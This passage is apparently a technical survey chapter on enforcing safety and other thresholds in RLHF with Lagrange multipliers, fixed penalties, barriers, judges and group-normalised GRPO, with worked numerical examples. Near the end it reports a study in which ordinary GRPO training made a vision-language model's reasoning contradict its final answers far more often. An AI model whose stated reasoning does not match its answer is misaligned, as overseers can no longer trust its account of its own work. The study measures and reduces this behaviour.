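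In Li and colleagues' example, the best achievable value is 0.300 at a threshold of 0.7 and 0.094 at a threshold of 0.9. It therefore falls at an average rate of 1.03 per unit of threshold, which is between the multipliers of 1 at 0.7 and 1.067 at 0.9. Most of the fall is lost helpfulness, since moving one percentage point of probability from $y_0$ to $y_1$ lowers helpfulness by 0.01. The rest comes from the KL penalty. Raising the threshold brings the policy closer to the reference below 0.7 and takes it further away above 0.7, so the penalty first shrinks and then grows. As a result, the rate is less than 1 below 0.7 and more than 1 above it.

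Multipliers for different objectives are comparable only if their reward models use comparable scales. Multiplying a safety reward and its threshold by 10 leaves the requirement unchanged but divides the multiplier by 10. A multiplier of 5 on safety and 0.5 on truthfulness therefore doesn't show that tightening the safety requirement would reduce the main objective more. To compare them, a developer can multiply each one by a threshold change that matters in practice, such as the increase that would halve the rate of harmful or false responses.

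## Training the model while the multipliers adjust

Nobody knows the correct multipliers before training, so most constrained RLHF methods search for them while they train the policy. Dai and colleagues do this with a modified PPO. Each iteration improves the policy slightly under the current multiplier, then adjusts the multiplier according to how harmful the responses were.

### One iteration of PPO with a multiplier

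An iteration starts with the current policy writing two responses to each prompt in a batch. The reward and cost models score each finished response, so these scores arrive only at its last token (tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model generates one at a time). The KL penalty applies at every token, and Dai and colleagues charge half of it to the reward and half to the cost. For the token $a_t$ at position $t$,

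$$\hat r_t=r_t-\frac{\beta}{2}\ln\frac{\pi(a_t|x,a_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|x,a_{<t})},\qquad \hat c_t=c_t+\frac{\beta}{2}\ln\frac{\pi(a_t|x,a_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|x,a_{<t})}$$

where $r_t$ and $c_t$ are zero except at the last token.

PPO then estimates an *advantage* for each token, which is how much higher the total score turned out than expected at that point. It does this once for the reward, giving $A_R$, and once for the cost, giving $A_C$. Apart from the details of clipping, the policy update uses the combination

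$$A=\frac{A_R-\lambda A_C}{1+\lambda}$$

Suppose a token has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1, meaning it made the response both more helpful and more harmful than expected. With $\lambda=1$ the combined advantage is 0.5, so PPO makes the token more likely, but with $\lambda=4$ it is −0.4, so PPO makes it less likely.

Dividing the update by $1+\lambda$ keeps its size reasonable when the multiplier is large, without changing its direction. *CSPO* (2026) explains this by defining $u=\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which lies between 0 and 1. The reward then has weight $1-u$ and the cost has weight $u$.

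The division also changes the KL penalty. The two halves' weights add up to 1, so the KL coefficient in the combined signal is always $\beta/2$. Multiplying the signal by $1+\lambda$, to compare it with the Lagrangian, gives a coefficient of $(1+\lambda)\beta/2$, which equals the intended $\beta$ only when $\lambda=1$. If training settles at a multiplier $\lambda^*$, the policy therefore solves a constrained problem with a KL coefficient of $(1+\lambda^*)\beta/2$, a value the developer did not choose.

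To update the policy, PPO compares each token's new probability with its old one. If $\rho$ is the ratio of the two, PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\text{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

Dai and colleagues used $\epsilon=0.1$, so raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage by more than 10% brings no further gain. This clipping prevents one batch from changing the policy too much.

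The formula printed by Dai and colleagues applies this expression to the reward and the cost separately, then subtracts the cost term from the reward term. Read literally, this reverses the clipping for the cost. Because a lower cost is better, the minimum leaves the update unlimited when the policy has already moved far in the right direction, and blocks it when the policy has moved far in the wrong direction. Combining the advantages first and clipping once avoids the problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method this way and notes that it takes relatively small changes to ordinary PPO code.

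The last step updates the multiplier:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,\mathcal{J}_C$$

Here $\mathcal{J}_C$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds its limit, and $\alpha$ is a step size. Because one batch gives a noisy estimate, the researchers use a moving average of the cost over recent batches. In their later rounds, the limit was −3 and $\alpha$ was 0.04. Suppose the multiplier is 1. If the average cost is −1, then $\mathcal{J}_C=2$ and the multiplier rises to 1.08. If the average cost is −4, it falls to 0.96.

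### Keeping the multiplier positive and bounded

A negative multiplier would reward the policy for harm. Updating $\ln\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$ prevents this, because $\lambda=e^{\ln\lambda}$ is always positive. The extra factor $\lambda_k$ in the update comes from the chain rule, because the derivative of $\lambda\mathcal{J}_C$ with respect to $\ln\lambda$ is $\lambda\mathcal{J}_C$.

That factor makes the multiplier change slowly when it is small and quickly when it is large. With $\alpha=0.04$ and a cost that stays 2 points above its limit, a multiplier that starts at 1 reaches about 4 after 10 updates and 61 after 14. Adding $\alpha\mathcal{J}_C$ to the multiplier itself would bring it only to 2.1 after 14 updates. If the multiplier starts at 0.001, the logarithmic update takes more than 6,000 iterations to double it. Without the factor $\lambda_k$, the multiplier still stays positive,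 and a given excess always changes it by the same percentage, which removes both extremes.

A developer can stop a multiplier from growing without limit by setting $\lambda=\lambda_{\max}\,\sigma(z)$ and updating $z$, which keeps $\lambda$ between 0 and $\lambda_{\max}$. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* that, under strict feasibility, restricting the multipliers to a bounded set does not change the problem as long as the set contains an optimal multiplier. If $\lambda_{\max}$ is below the optimal multiplier, the trained model will not meet the threshold.

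The sigmoid also has slow regions, because it flattens near both ends. At 99% of the cap, a change in $z$ moves the multiplier about 25 times less than at half the cap. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports a similar problem with the method of Moskovitz and colleagues, which used the similar tanh function to keep multipliers between −1 and 1. The multipliers stayed high too long after the policy met the constraints, and low too long after it stopped meeting them. The 2025 paper replaces tanh with clipping, which limits the multipliers without slowing their changes near the limits.

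### Why training can oscillate

The multiplier depends on past violations, so it reacts late. It keeps rising while the cost is above its limit, even after passing the correct value. By the time the cost reaches the limit, the multiplier is too high and pushes the cost far below the limit. The multiplier then falls while the cost stays below the limit, drops below the correct value, and the cycle starts again.

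The two-response problem from the previous section shows how large the swings can be. The unsafe response is the more helpful one, the policy may give it at most 30% of the time, and the correct multiplier is 1. Li and colleagues use a step size of 0.6 for both the policy and the multiplier. Suppose training starts at the reference policy, which is already the solution, but with the multiplier at zero, and updates both at once:

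| Update | Multiplier | Share of unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 30% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 78% |
| 8 | 1.7 | 75% |
| 12 | 2.3 | 18% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 2% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 1% |
| 24 | 0.4 | 2% |
| 28 | 0.0 | 13% |
| 32 | 0.1 | 62% |
| 36 | 1.2 | 82% |

These figures assume natural-gradient steps for the policy, where the size of a step is measured by how much the response probabilities change. After 36 updates, the policy is worse than at the start. The standard method also failed to converge in Li and colleagues' own run on this problem.

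Larger systems behave this way too. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel trained simulated robots under cost limits. They saw either oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most environments, and the severity depended on the multiplier's step size.

### Does the KL penalty stop it?

Li and colleagues explain the oscillation with a simpler problem, in which one player chooses $x$ to maximise $\sigma xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to minimise it. (Here $\sigma$ is a positive constant; the paper treats the general version, with vectors and a matrix.) The solution is $x=y=0$. Gradient steps of size $\alpha$ give

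$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\alpha\sigma y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\alpha\sigma x_t$$

The eigenvalues of this update are $1\pm i\alpha\sigma$. The imaginary part makes the point $(x,y)$ rotate around the solution. Their magnitude, $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2\sigma^2}$, is greater than 1, so the point also moves away from the solution at every step. A smaller step size slows this growth but doesn't stop it. With $\alpha\sigma=0.1$, the distance from the solution grows by 0.5% per step and is 145 times as large after 1,000 steps.

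RLHF differs from this example because the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference. The effect is easy to calculate for the two-response problem. Let $z$ be the error in the log-odds of the unsafe response and $\ell$ the error in the multiplier. Near the solution, with step sizes $a$ for the policy and $b$ for the multiplier,

$$z_{t+1}\approx(1-a\beta)z_t-a\ell_t,\qquad \ell_{t+1}\approx\ell_t+bv z_t$$

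where $v$ is the variance of the safety score, 0.21 here. While the errors rotate, each update multiplies the size of the swings by

$$\sqrt{1-a\beta+abv}$$

With $\beta=0$ this is always above 1, as in the bilinear example. With a KL penalty, the swings shrink if $bv<\beta$. Li and colleagues' settings ($\beta=0.05$, $b=0.6$) give $bv=0.126$, so the swings grow by 2.3% per update. Lowering the multiplier's step size $b$ to 0.1 reduces $bv$ to 0.021, so the swings shrink by 0.9% per update.

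The bilinear example therefore carries over only in part. Li and colleagues correctly note that the usual convergence theorem does not apply, because it needs curvature in both the policy and the multiplier, and the Lagrangian is linear in the multiplier. But training can still converge without that guarantee. In their two-response problem, a smaller step for the multiplier is enough to make the standard method converge near the solution.

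The swings also depend on the order of the updates. If the multiplier's update uses the cost of the *new* policy, the factor becomes $\sqrt{1-a\beta}$, and the swings shrink even with $b=0.6$. A moving average brings back some of the delay, because it still includes responses from older policies.

The condition $bv<\beta$ is only a rough guide for a real language model, because PPO's steps are noisy and a neural network cannot adjust each response separately. But it explains why a step size that works for one cost model may fail for another. Multiplying all costs by 10 multiplies their variance by 100, so the largest stable step for the multiplier is 100 times smaller.

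### The average policy and the last one

Standard methods often guarantee that the constraints hold on *average* over all iterations, but individual policies can still violate them. In the run in the table, the share of unsafe responses averages 28.5% from update 6 to update 35, roughly one full cycle, which is within the 30% limit. But the share at individual updates ranges from under 1% to over 80%, so a developer who deploys the last policy could get one that is far over the limit.

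The developer also cannot deploy the average policy, because averaging the parameters of several neural networks does not produce a network with their average behaviour. Pandit and colleagues cite this as a reason to avoid multipliers. A developer could reproduce the average exactly by saving every version and picking one at random for each prompt, but this means storing many models and knowingly serving responses from the bad ones. It is more practical to save several versions and choose one that meets the threshold on separate prompts. However, a version saved as the policy swings across the threshold may not be the most helpful one that meets it.

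### Anticipating the next violation

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel reduced the delay with a method from control engineering. The usual multiplier uses integral control, meaning it is proportional to the sum of all past violations. They added a proportional term, which depends only on the current violation and so responds at once. In one task with a simulated four-legged robot, this damped the oscillation at all four cost limits they tried. It also made the results much less sensitive to the multiplier's step size. A full PID controller adds a third term that depends on how fast the violation is changing.

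The extra terms must be tuned, and good settings may be harder to find when several objectives are enforced. *LOCU* (2026) tested a PID method on a task with multiple constraints and found that it followed the limits fairly steadily only in a narrow range of settings. All the constraints act on the same policy, so a correction for one disturbs the others.

Li and colleagues' *optimistic* method is closely related. It first predicts the next policy and multiplier, then makes the real update using the predictions. For language models they simplify this and correct only the multiplier. If $g_t$ is the usual update direction, they replace it with

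$$2g_t-g_{t-1}=g_t+(g_t-g_{t-1})$$

which assumes that the latest change will continue. If the cost was 0.4 above its limit and is now 0.1 above it, the corrected value is −0.2. The multiplier starts to fall before the policy reaches the limit, which is what prevents the overshoot.

Adding up these corrected steps from 1 to $T$ gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2g_t-g_{t-1})=\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t+g_T-g_0$$

Apart from a constant, this is the sum of past violations plus the current one. The optimistic multiplier update is thus integral and proportional control with equal weights on the two terms, except that Li and colleagues apply it to $\ln\lambda$. In the two-response problem, with the original step sizes of 0.6, applying the correction directly to the multiplier makes the swings shrink by about 1.3% per update instead of growing by 2.3%.

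### What the optimistic method guarantees

Li and colleagues prove that the full method converges in its last iterate. The theorem assumes strict feasibility, bounded rewards, and a reference policy that gives every response at least some minimum probability $p_{\min}$. It also assumes that each update can choose freely among all possible policies and calculate averages exactly. With suitable step sizes,

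$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\text{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi_t)\big]+\|\lambda^*-\hat\lambda_t\|^2\;\le\;K\rho^{\,t-1},\qquad 0<\rho<1$$

where $K$ is a constant and the hats mark the current policy and multipliers. The error bound shrinks by the same factor at every step, which mathematicians call linear convergence. Ding and colleagues had already proved last-iterate convergence for an optimistic method in constrained Markov decision processes, and *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) is a more recent contribution to that literature.

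For neural policies, the guarantee is weaker. Some policy that the network can represent must beat every threshold by a margin, small changes in the parameters must cause only small changes in the log-probabilities, and the error in each update must be limited. The bound then has a second term,

$$\frac{2(1-\rho^t)}{1-\rho}\,\text{gap}(\varepsilon,p_{\min})$$

in which $\varepsilon$ measures the error per update. Training approaches a neighbourhood of the best solution, and this term sets the neighbourhood's size. With $\rho=0.99$, it tends to 200 times the gap. The dependence on $p_{\min}$ is awkward for language models, because the least likely of all possible long responses has an almost unimaginably small probability. So the result supports the design of the method, but it doesn't give a developer a usable estimate of how close a trained model is to its threshold.

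The experiment tests a simpler algorithm than the one the theorem covers. It uses PPO instead of natural gradients and applies optimism only to the multiplier. Li and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B and used the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues had released. They took their data from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training prompts and 3,000 test prompts. The standard method ended training with worse safety scores, while the optimistic method met the constraint and kept a competitive reward. In evaluation, the optimistic method scored higher on both helpfulness and safety.

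However, the researchers chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable. Their learning rate for the policy was about five times that of Dai and colleagues, and their step size for the multiplier was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04. The reward and cost models used in training also scored the results. The experiment therefore shows that, on these scores, optimism makes training more stable when the steps are large, but not that it improves on a standard run with well-chosen steps or that people would prefer the responses.

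### Replacing the multiplier with a fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues avoid the moving multiplier by using the rectified (one-sided) penalty from the previous section. They maximise

$$\mathcal{J}_R(\pi)-\Lambda\,\max\{\mathcal{J}_C(\pi),0\}$$

with a fixed weight $\Lambda$, plus the usual KL penalty.

The rectified penalty still gives the correct result when the weight is too high. In the two-response problem, raising the weight in an ordinary weighted sum from the correct value of 1 to 1.1 lowers the share of unsafe responses from 30% to 5.5%. With the rectified penalty, any weight of 1 or more gives exactly 30%, because exceeding the safety requirement brings no gain. A weight of 0.9 is still too low and leaves 76% of responses unsafe.

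In general, the penalty is exact when $\Lambda$ is at least the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$. A policy that breaks the limit by $s$ can improve the main objective by at most $\lambda^*s$ over the best policy that meets the limit, so a penalty of $\Lambda s$ cancels the gain. The developer therefore needs only an upper bound on $\lambda^*$.

The paper's theorem is looser. It states that the best policy under the penalty breaks the limit by at most $\epsilon$ if $\Lambda\ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ bounds the size of the reward. (If rewards can be negative, two policies can differ in reward by $2R_{\max}$, so the weight should be twice as large.) With rewards between 0 and 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, the required weight is 100. Pandit and colleagues instead chose a moderate weight by testing several values, and their algorithm does not use $R_{\max}$. The theorem does not certify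 the models they trained, although they call the method certifiable.

The penalty also switches on and off abruptly at the limit. With a large weight, a policy near the limit therefore alternates between updates with no safety penalty and updates dominated by it. Training estimates the average cost from samples, so noise alone can switch the penalty on or off.

Human judges compared the new model's responses with those of the Safe RLHF model on 1,172 prompts. Counting a tie as half a win, the new model won about 54% of the comparisons on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, the new cost model classed 106 of the new model's responses as safe, compared with 22 of the Safe RLHF model's. The two models differ in both cost model and penalty, so these results do not show how much the penalty contributed. With the same cost model, threshold and KL penalty, both methods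 would reach the same policy if each solved its problem fully. Any advantage of the fixed penalty would therefore have to come from easier training, for example because it avoids a poorly tuned multiplier.

### Calculating the multiplier from the current margin

Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *L3Ms*, keep a variable weight but calculate it directly from how well the model currently meets each threshold. Their method merges supervised fine-tuning with preference training. It trains the model to predict the example answers while requiring minimum average rewards on the model's own responses.

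They enforce these with a *logarithmic barrier*, a penalty that grows steeply as the model approaches a threshold from the safe side. If $m$ is the margin by which the average reward exceeds its threshold, and there are $k$ constraints, the barrier acts like a multiplier of

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{\mu}{k\,\max(m,\mu^2)}$$

The parameter $\mu$ starts high and shrinks during training. With one constraint and $\mu=0.1$, a margin of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.2, a margin of 0.05 gives 2, and any violation gives 10. The weight does not accumulate past violations, so it avoids the main source of delay, although the researchers estimate the margin with a moving average, which still adds some. Training settles where $\hat\lambda$ equals the optimal multiplier, which leaves a small margin of $\mu/(k\lambda^*)$ that shrinks with $\mu$.

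In one test they trained LLaMA-7B on instructional conversations and required the average response to have between 100 and 125 tokens. The average came out at 111.7, with almost no loss in the main objective. They then set minimums on helpfulness and harmlessness and compared the barrier with a learned multiplier. Both methods met the constraints. The learned multiplier exceeded them by more than necessary and did slightly worse on the main objective:

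| Minimum helpfulness | Minimum harmlessness | Loss with learned multiplier | Loss with barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.822 | 0.818 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.822 | 0.814 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.825 | 0.820 |

The loss is the average negative log-probability per token, so lower is better. These differences are tiny, and the loss varied by about 0.3 between examples. The researchers also remark that learned multipliers were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, which may be a more useful finding. The barrier avoids the need to set that rate but requires a schedule for $\mu$, and Dhillon and colleagues acknowledge that convergence is not guaranteed for language models.

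### Judging each response

*The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), which uses a set of judges to check whether each response satisfies every constraint, instead of using multipliers and thresholds on averages. Some judges are programs that match text or run code, and others are language models that assess qualities such as safety, factual accuracy and needless refusal.

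In one version of the method, a response $y$ that passes every judge receives

$$\sigma\big(R(x,y)-R(x,\bar y)\big)$$

where $\bar y$ is a baseline answer to the same prompt. This is the estimated probability that $y$ is better than the baseline. A response that fails any judge receives zero. Training subtracts the batch average, so it discourages failures and weak responses and encourages strong ones that pass. The method also reduces the reward as the response becomes more likely than under the reference policy, down to zero at a set limit. Two other versions train the model to prefer the best passing response over the worst failing one, or to imitate the best passing response.

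Unlike a threshold on the average, this method doesn't let good responses offset bad ones. But it gives the developer no direct way to set an acceptable failure rate, and it doesn't always eliminate failures. Suppose one way to answer a prompt scores 0.9 but fails a judge 10% of the time, unpredictably, while another scores 0.7 and always passes. The first averages 0.81, so training favours it. Xu and colleagues prove that the failure rate tends to zero, but they assume that the best policy under this reward never fails, which rules out such cases.

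CGPO also sorts prompts into tasks such as general chat, mathematics and harmful requests, each with its own reward model, judges and training settings. With Llama 3.0 70B, CGPO improved on PPO by 7.4% on AlpacaEval-2, a test of general chat, and by 5% on HumanEval, a coding test. PPO's coding scores fell sharply partway through training, while CGPO's kept improving. The experiment compared CGPO with PPO and DPO, so it does not show whether judges work better than a well-tuned multiplier.

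### Signs of trouble in the training curves

In a healthy run, the multiplier rises while the average cost is above its limit and falls once the policy meets that limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) shows this over just 20 training steps, starting from a model already trained with a fixed multiplier of 2. If the limit affects the result, the multiplier should eventually level off above zero, with the average cost at the limit.

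When something goes wrong, the two curves together usually narrow down the cause:

| Multiplier | Average cost | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs without limit | Flat, above the limit | The policy cannot reach the threshold |
| Climbs without limit | Still falling | The policy learns too slowly for the multiplier's step size |
| Stuck near zero | Below the limit | The threshold has no effect |
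| Stuck near zero | Above the limit | A sign error, or a multiplier too small to recover |
| Stays high | Well below the limit | A sigmoid or tanh near its upper end |
| Swings up and down | Swings around the limit | The multiplier's step is too large, or its cost estimate is out of date |

If the multiplier rises while the cost stays flat, the threshold may be impossible for any policy to meet, or the training settings may be preventing this policy from meeting it. The earlier test, which trains on the enforced objective alone, helps distinguish the two cases, provided the run uses a weaker KL penalty.

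A multiplier near zero is a problem if it fails to respond when the cost later rises above its limit. With the logarithmic update, setting a minimum multiplier, such as 0.01, shortens the recovery. Integral control has a similar problem if the running sum of violations keeps falling while the multiplier is held at zero, because the sum has to climb back before the multiplier can rise. Engineers call this windup, and *SPPID* (2026) corrects for it in its controller for inequality constraints.

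Sampling noise can look like oscillation, but it moves the cost from batch to batch and leaves the multiplier almost flat. In a true oscillation, the multiplier peaks as the cost falls back through its limit, well after the cost has peaked. If the oscillation is real, the simplest remedy is to reduce the multiplier's step size. Averaging the cost over more batches smooths the curve, but it adds delay and can make the swings larger.

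## Enforcing thresholds under group-normalised training

PPO relies on a *value model*, a separate network that predicts how well an unfinished response will score. Constrained PPO usually needs one for the reward and another for the cost, which takes memory and computation. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without value models. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each one with the rest. If the responses score $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

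$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean score and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation. Scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3 give advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, and the policy update then uses PPO's clipping.

Subtracting the group mean removes any threshold from the scores, which is harmless because the threshold is used only in the multiplier update. Dividing by the standard deviation causes more problems.

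### Combining before standardising

The obvious way to add constraints is to combine the scores using the current multipliers and give GRPO the result. With a main reward $R$ and costs $C_k$, the combined score is

$$S_i=\lambda_R R_i-\sum_k\lambda_k C_{k,i}$$

Here $\lambda_R$ is the weight on the main reward, which is 1 in the ordinary Lagrangian. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* instead makes all the weights add up to 1, so $\lambda_R$ falls as the multipliers rise.

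To see how much each score contributes, let $Z_R$ and $Z_k$ be the reward and the costs after standardising each within the group. Then $R_i-\bar R=\sigma_R Z_{R,i}$, and likewise for each cost. Substituting these into GRPO's formula gives

$$A_i=\frac{S_i-\bar S}{\sigma_S}=\frac{\lambda_R\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}Z_{R,i}-\sum_k\frac{\lambda_k\sigma_k}{\sigma_S}Z_{k,i}$$

The effective weight on cost $k$ is therefore $\lambda_k\sigma_k/\sigma_S$, not $\lambda_k$. The denominator $\sigma_S$ depends on all the multipliers, so changing one of them changes the effective weight of every term.

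For example, take four responses to a risky prompt. Their helpfulness scores are 1, −1, 1 and −1, and their costs are 2, 2, −2 and −2, so $\sigma_R=1$ and $\sigma_C=2$. With $\lambda_R$ fixed at 1, the weights are:

| Multiplier on cost | $\sigma_S$ | Effective weight on helpfulness | Effective weight on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
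| 2 | 4.12 | 0.24 | 0.97 |

Raising the multiplier from 0 to 2 cuts the effective weight on helpfulness by three quarters, although $\lambda_R$ has not changed.

This distortion arises between prompts. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* describes it as a change in the *relative* weights of the other terms, but that is not quite right within one group, where every term has the same denominator and a third multiplier cannot alter the ratio between two others. Suppose four answers to a gardening question have the same helpfulness scores as above but are all equally safe. Then $\sigma_S$ is 1 whatever the multiplier, and helpfulness keeps its full weight. At a multiplier of 2, the gardening prompt has about four times as much influence on helpfulness as the risky prompt.

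The opposite case is more serious. If four responses are equally helpful but differ in cost, then $\sigma_S=\lambda\sigma_C$, so the effective weight on cost is exactly 1 whether the multiplier $\lambda$ is 5 or 0.01.

### Standardising each score first

The remedy in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* is to standardise each score separately and then combine the results:

$$A_i=\lambda_R Z_{R,i}-\sum_k\lambda_k Z_{k,i}$$

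The weights on the standardised scores are now the multipliers themselves, in every group where the scores vary. But the update no longer follows the original Lagrangian exactly, as the paper acknowledges. The risky prompt shows why. At a multiplier of 1, the possible advantages are:

| Response | Combine, then standardise | Standardise, then combine | Subtract the mean only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmful | −0.45 | 0 | −1 |
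| Unhelpful and harmful | −1.34 | −2 | −3 |
| Helpful and safe | 1.34 | 2 | 3 |
| Unhelpful and safe | 0.45 | 0 | 1 |

The last column follows the Lagrangian, which puts the safe, unhelpful response 2 points ahead of the harmful, helpful one. Combining the helpfulness scores and costs before standardising preserves the relative gaps between responses in the group. Standardising them separately first gives the two responses equal scores, because it halves the costs and leaves the helpfulness scores unchanged. In effect, it replaces the multiplier $\lambda$ with $\lambda\sigma_R/\sigma_C$, which varies from prompt to prompt.

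Normalising a yes/no cost within each group penalises violations more in groups where they are rare. In a group of eight, a response that breaks a rule ends up $3.0\lambda$ behind the compliant responses on that term if it is the only one to break it, but only $2.0\lambda$ behind if four responses do. The multiplier update still uses the raw violation rate, so training can meet the threshold, but the resulting policy may not be the most helpful one that meets it.

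### Dropping the standard deviation

Another option is to subtract the mean and leave out the division. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues did this in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (October 2026), using a variant called Dr. GRPO. They show that the expected update is then the gradient of the Lagrangian multiplied by $1-1/G$. The factor appears because each response's own score is part of the mean. With their groups of eight, it is 7/8, which only changes the step size. The result holds at the start of each update, before clipping takes effect and before the researchers filter the training data.

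Without division by the group's standard deviation, a score with a wide range dominates one with a narrow range until the Lagrange multiplier compensates. Groups with widely spread scores also produce larger updates.

Lamb and colleagues trained agents to complete tasks within a stated budget of steps, tool calls or tokens. They set a separate limit, with its own multiplier, on the probability of exceeding each of six budgets, so that staying well within a generous budget could not offset exceeding a tight one. They point out that in all three versions of GRPO, if every attempt in a group exceeds the budget, the penalty is the same for all of them and cancels out, however high the multiplier. If every attempt also fails the task, the policy learns nothing from the group. This can easily happen early in training, when budgets are tight and the agent is still poor at the task.

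To get a signal from such groups, the researchers added a fixed penalty term that grows with how far an attempt exceeds its budget. They compared ten reward designs on Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, measuring the share of tasks the agent solved within budget. With multipliers alone, the agent fell an average of 7.5 percentage points short of the best design at each budget. Adding the penalty reduced the gap to 2.9 points, the smallest of the ten. A much simpler rule, which gives no reward to any attempt that exceeds its budget, came close at 3.3 points.

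Most of these comparisons used a single training run, so the difference between 2.9 and 3.3 means little. Lamb and colleagues used Dr. GRPO for every design, so the experiment does not show whether an exact gradient improves the result.

### Gridworld, driving and arithmetic

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* compares combining first with standardising first in three settings. The simplest is a ten-by-ten grid on which an agent must reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low. The researchers set a 1% limit on the rate of each violation and trained five agents with each method.

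When the terms were combined before standardising, both violation rates soon fell almost to zero and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. When each term was standardised first, agents used more of the permitted 1%, and results varied less between runs. In a separate test with fixed weights, a weight of 0.01 on lava made agents trained by combining first avoid it almost completely. A likely cause is that agents earn a reward only by reaching the goal, so all the attempts in a group often earn the same reward. In those groups, any positive weight on lava acts as a full weight.

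The second setting is NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark. The policy was a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model already trained on recorded driving. The researchers optimised progress, comfort and similar qualities, and required 99% compliance on avoiding collisions, staying in the drivable area and driving in the right direction. The overall score runs from 0 to 1.

| Training | Overall score, real scenes | Overall score, synthetic scenes | Stayed in drivable area, real scenes |
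|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond recorded driving | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% |
| GRPO, best fixed weights | 0.623 | 0.385 | 76.5% |
| GRPO with multipliers, combining first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 88.7% |
| GRPO with multipliers, standardising first | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% |
| PPO with multipliers | 0.737 | 0.536 | 89.1% |

Standardising the scores before combining them worked better than combining them first in both kinds of scene, but no method kept the car in the drivable area 99% of the time on these difficult test scenes. When the scores were combined first, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum and the weight on the main reward fell towards zero, yet the car's progress along the route kept increasing. Another possible explanation for this is that when every trajectory in a group stays in the drivable area, they all get the same score for it. Only the main reward then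 varies, and standardising the combined score restores its full weight.

The third setting is GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, rewarding short answers and setting minimums for correctness, proper format and valid whole-number answers. The table shows the share of correct answers, with average length in brackets.

| Parameters | GRPO, combining first | GRPO, standardising first | PPO |
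|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 64.0% (247 tokens) | 71.2% (293) | 60.4% (347) |
| 3 billion | 75.1% (335) | 80.2% (350) | 64.2% (753) |
| 7 billion | 73.1% (120) | 88.7% (257) | 89.1% (328) |

Of these three methods, combining first gave the shortest answers at every model size, but it was always less accurate than standardising first, and the gap was widest in the largest model. PPO matched the better GRPO method on correctness with the largest model and beat it on synthetic driving scenes. GRPO's clearest advantage here is therefore that it needs no value model, rather than that it enforces constraints better.

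### Consistent reasoning about images

A model can give the right answer after reasoning that points to a different one. In *Faithful GRPO* (2026), Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO made this more common. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model on questions about the positions of objects in images, rewarding only correct and properly formatted answers. Over 1,000 steps, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, but the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the answer rose from 7.4% to 26.1%.

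Three minimums then applied. An AI judge had to find the reasoning consistent with the answer at least 95% of the time. A judge that could see the image had to accept at least 95% of the visual claims on average. The boxes the model drew around objects had to have an average overlap score of at least 0.7 with the annotated boxes. The first two requirements counted only responses with correct answers, because the model could otherwise meet them with coherent, visually accurate reasoning that led to wrong answers.

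Kancheti and colleagues standardise each score separately and add the results, weighted by multipliers. One reason they give is that a constraint score would otherwise cancel when every response to a prompt has the same constraint score, but it cancels either way because subtracting the mean leaves zero. Separate standardising helps only when the constraint scores differ.

On seven spatial-reasoning benchmarks, the method raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 65.2% to 67.2%, with gains on five of the seven. Contradictory reasoning fell to 1.7%, and the share of accurate visual claims rose from 72.7% to 86.0%. GPT-5.4 judged the final responses, while a different model was the judge during training, so the improvement is not just the result of overfitting to one judge. A smaller 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 61.3% to 62.4%.

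The researchers also tested whether the multipliers needed to adapt:

| Training of the larger model | Accuracy | Contradictory reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Separate standardising, all multipliers fixed at 1 | 66.3% | 1.1% |
| Separate standardising, adaptive multipliers | 67.2% | 1.7% |

Fixed multipliers produced nearly all the improvement in consistency and about half the gain in accuracy. Adapting them raised accuracy by almost one more point but slightly reduced consistency, a reasonable trade when consistency already exceeds its minimum. The fixed value of 1 also happened to work well.

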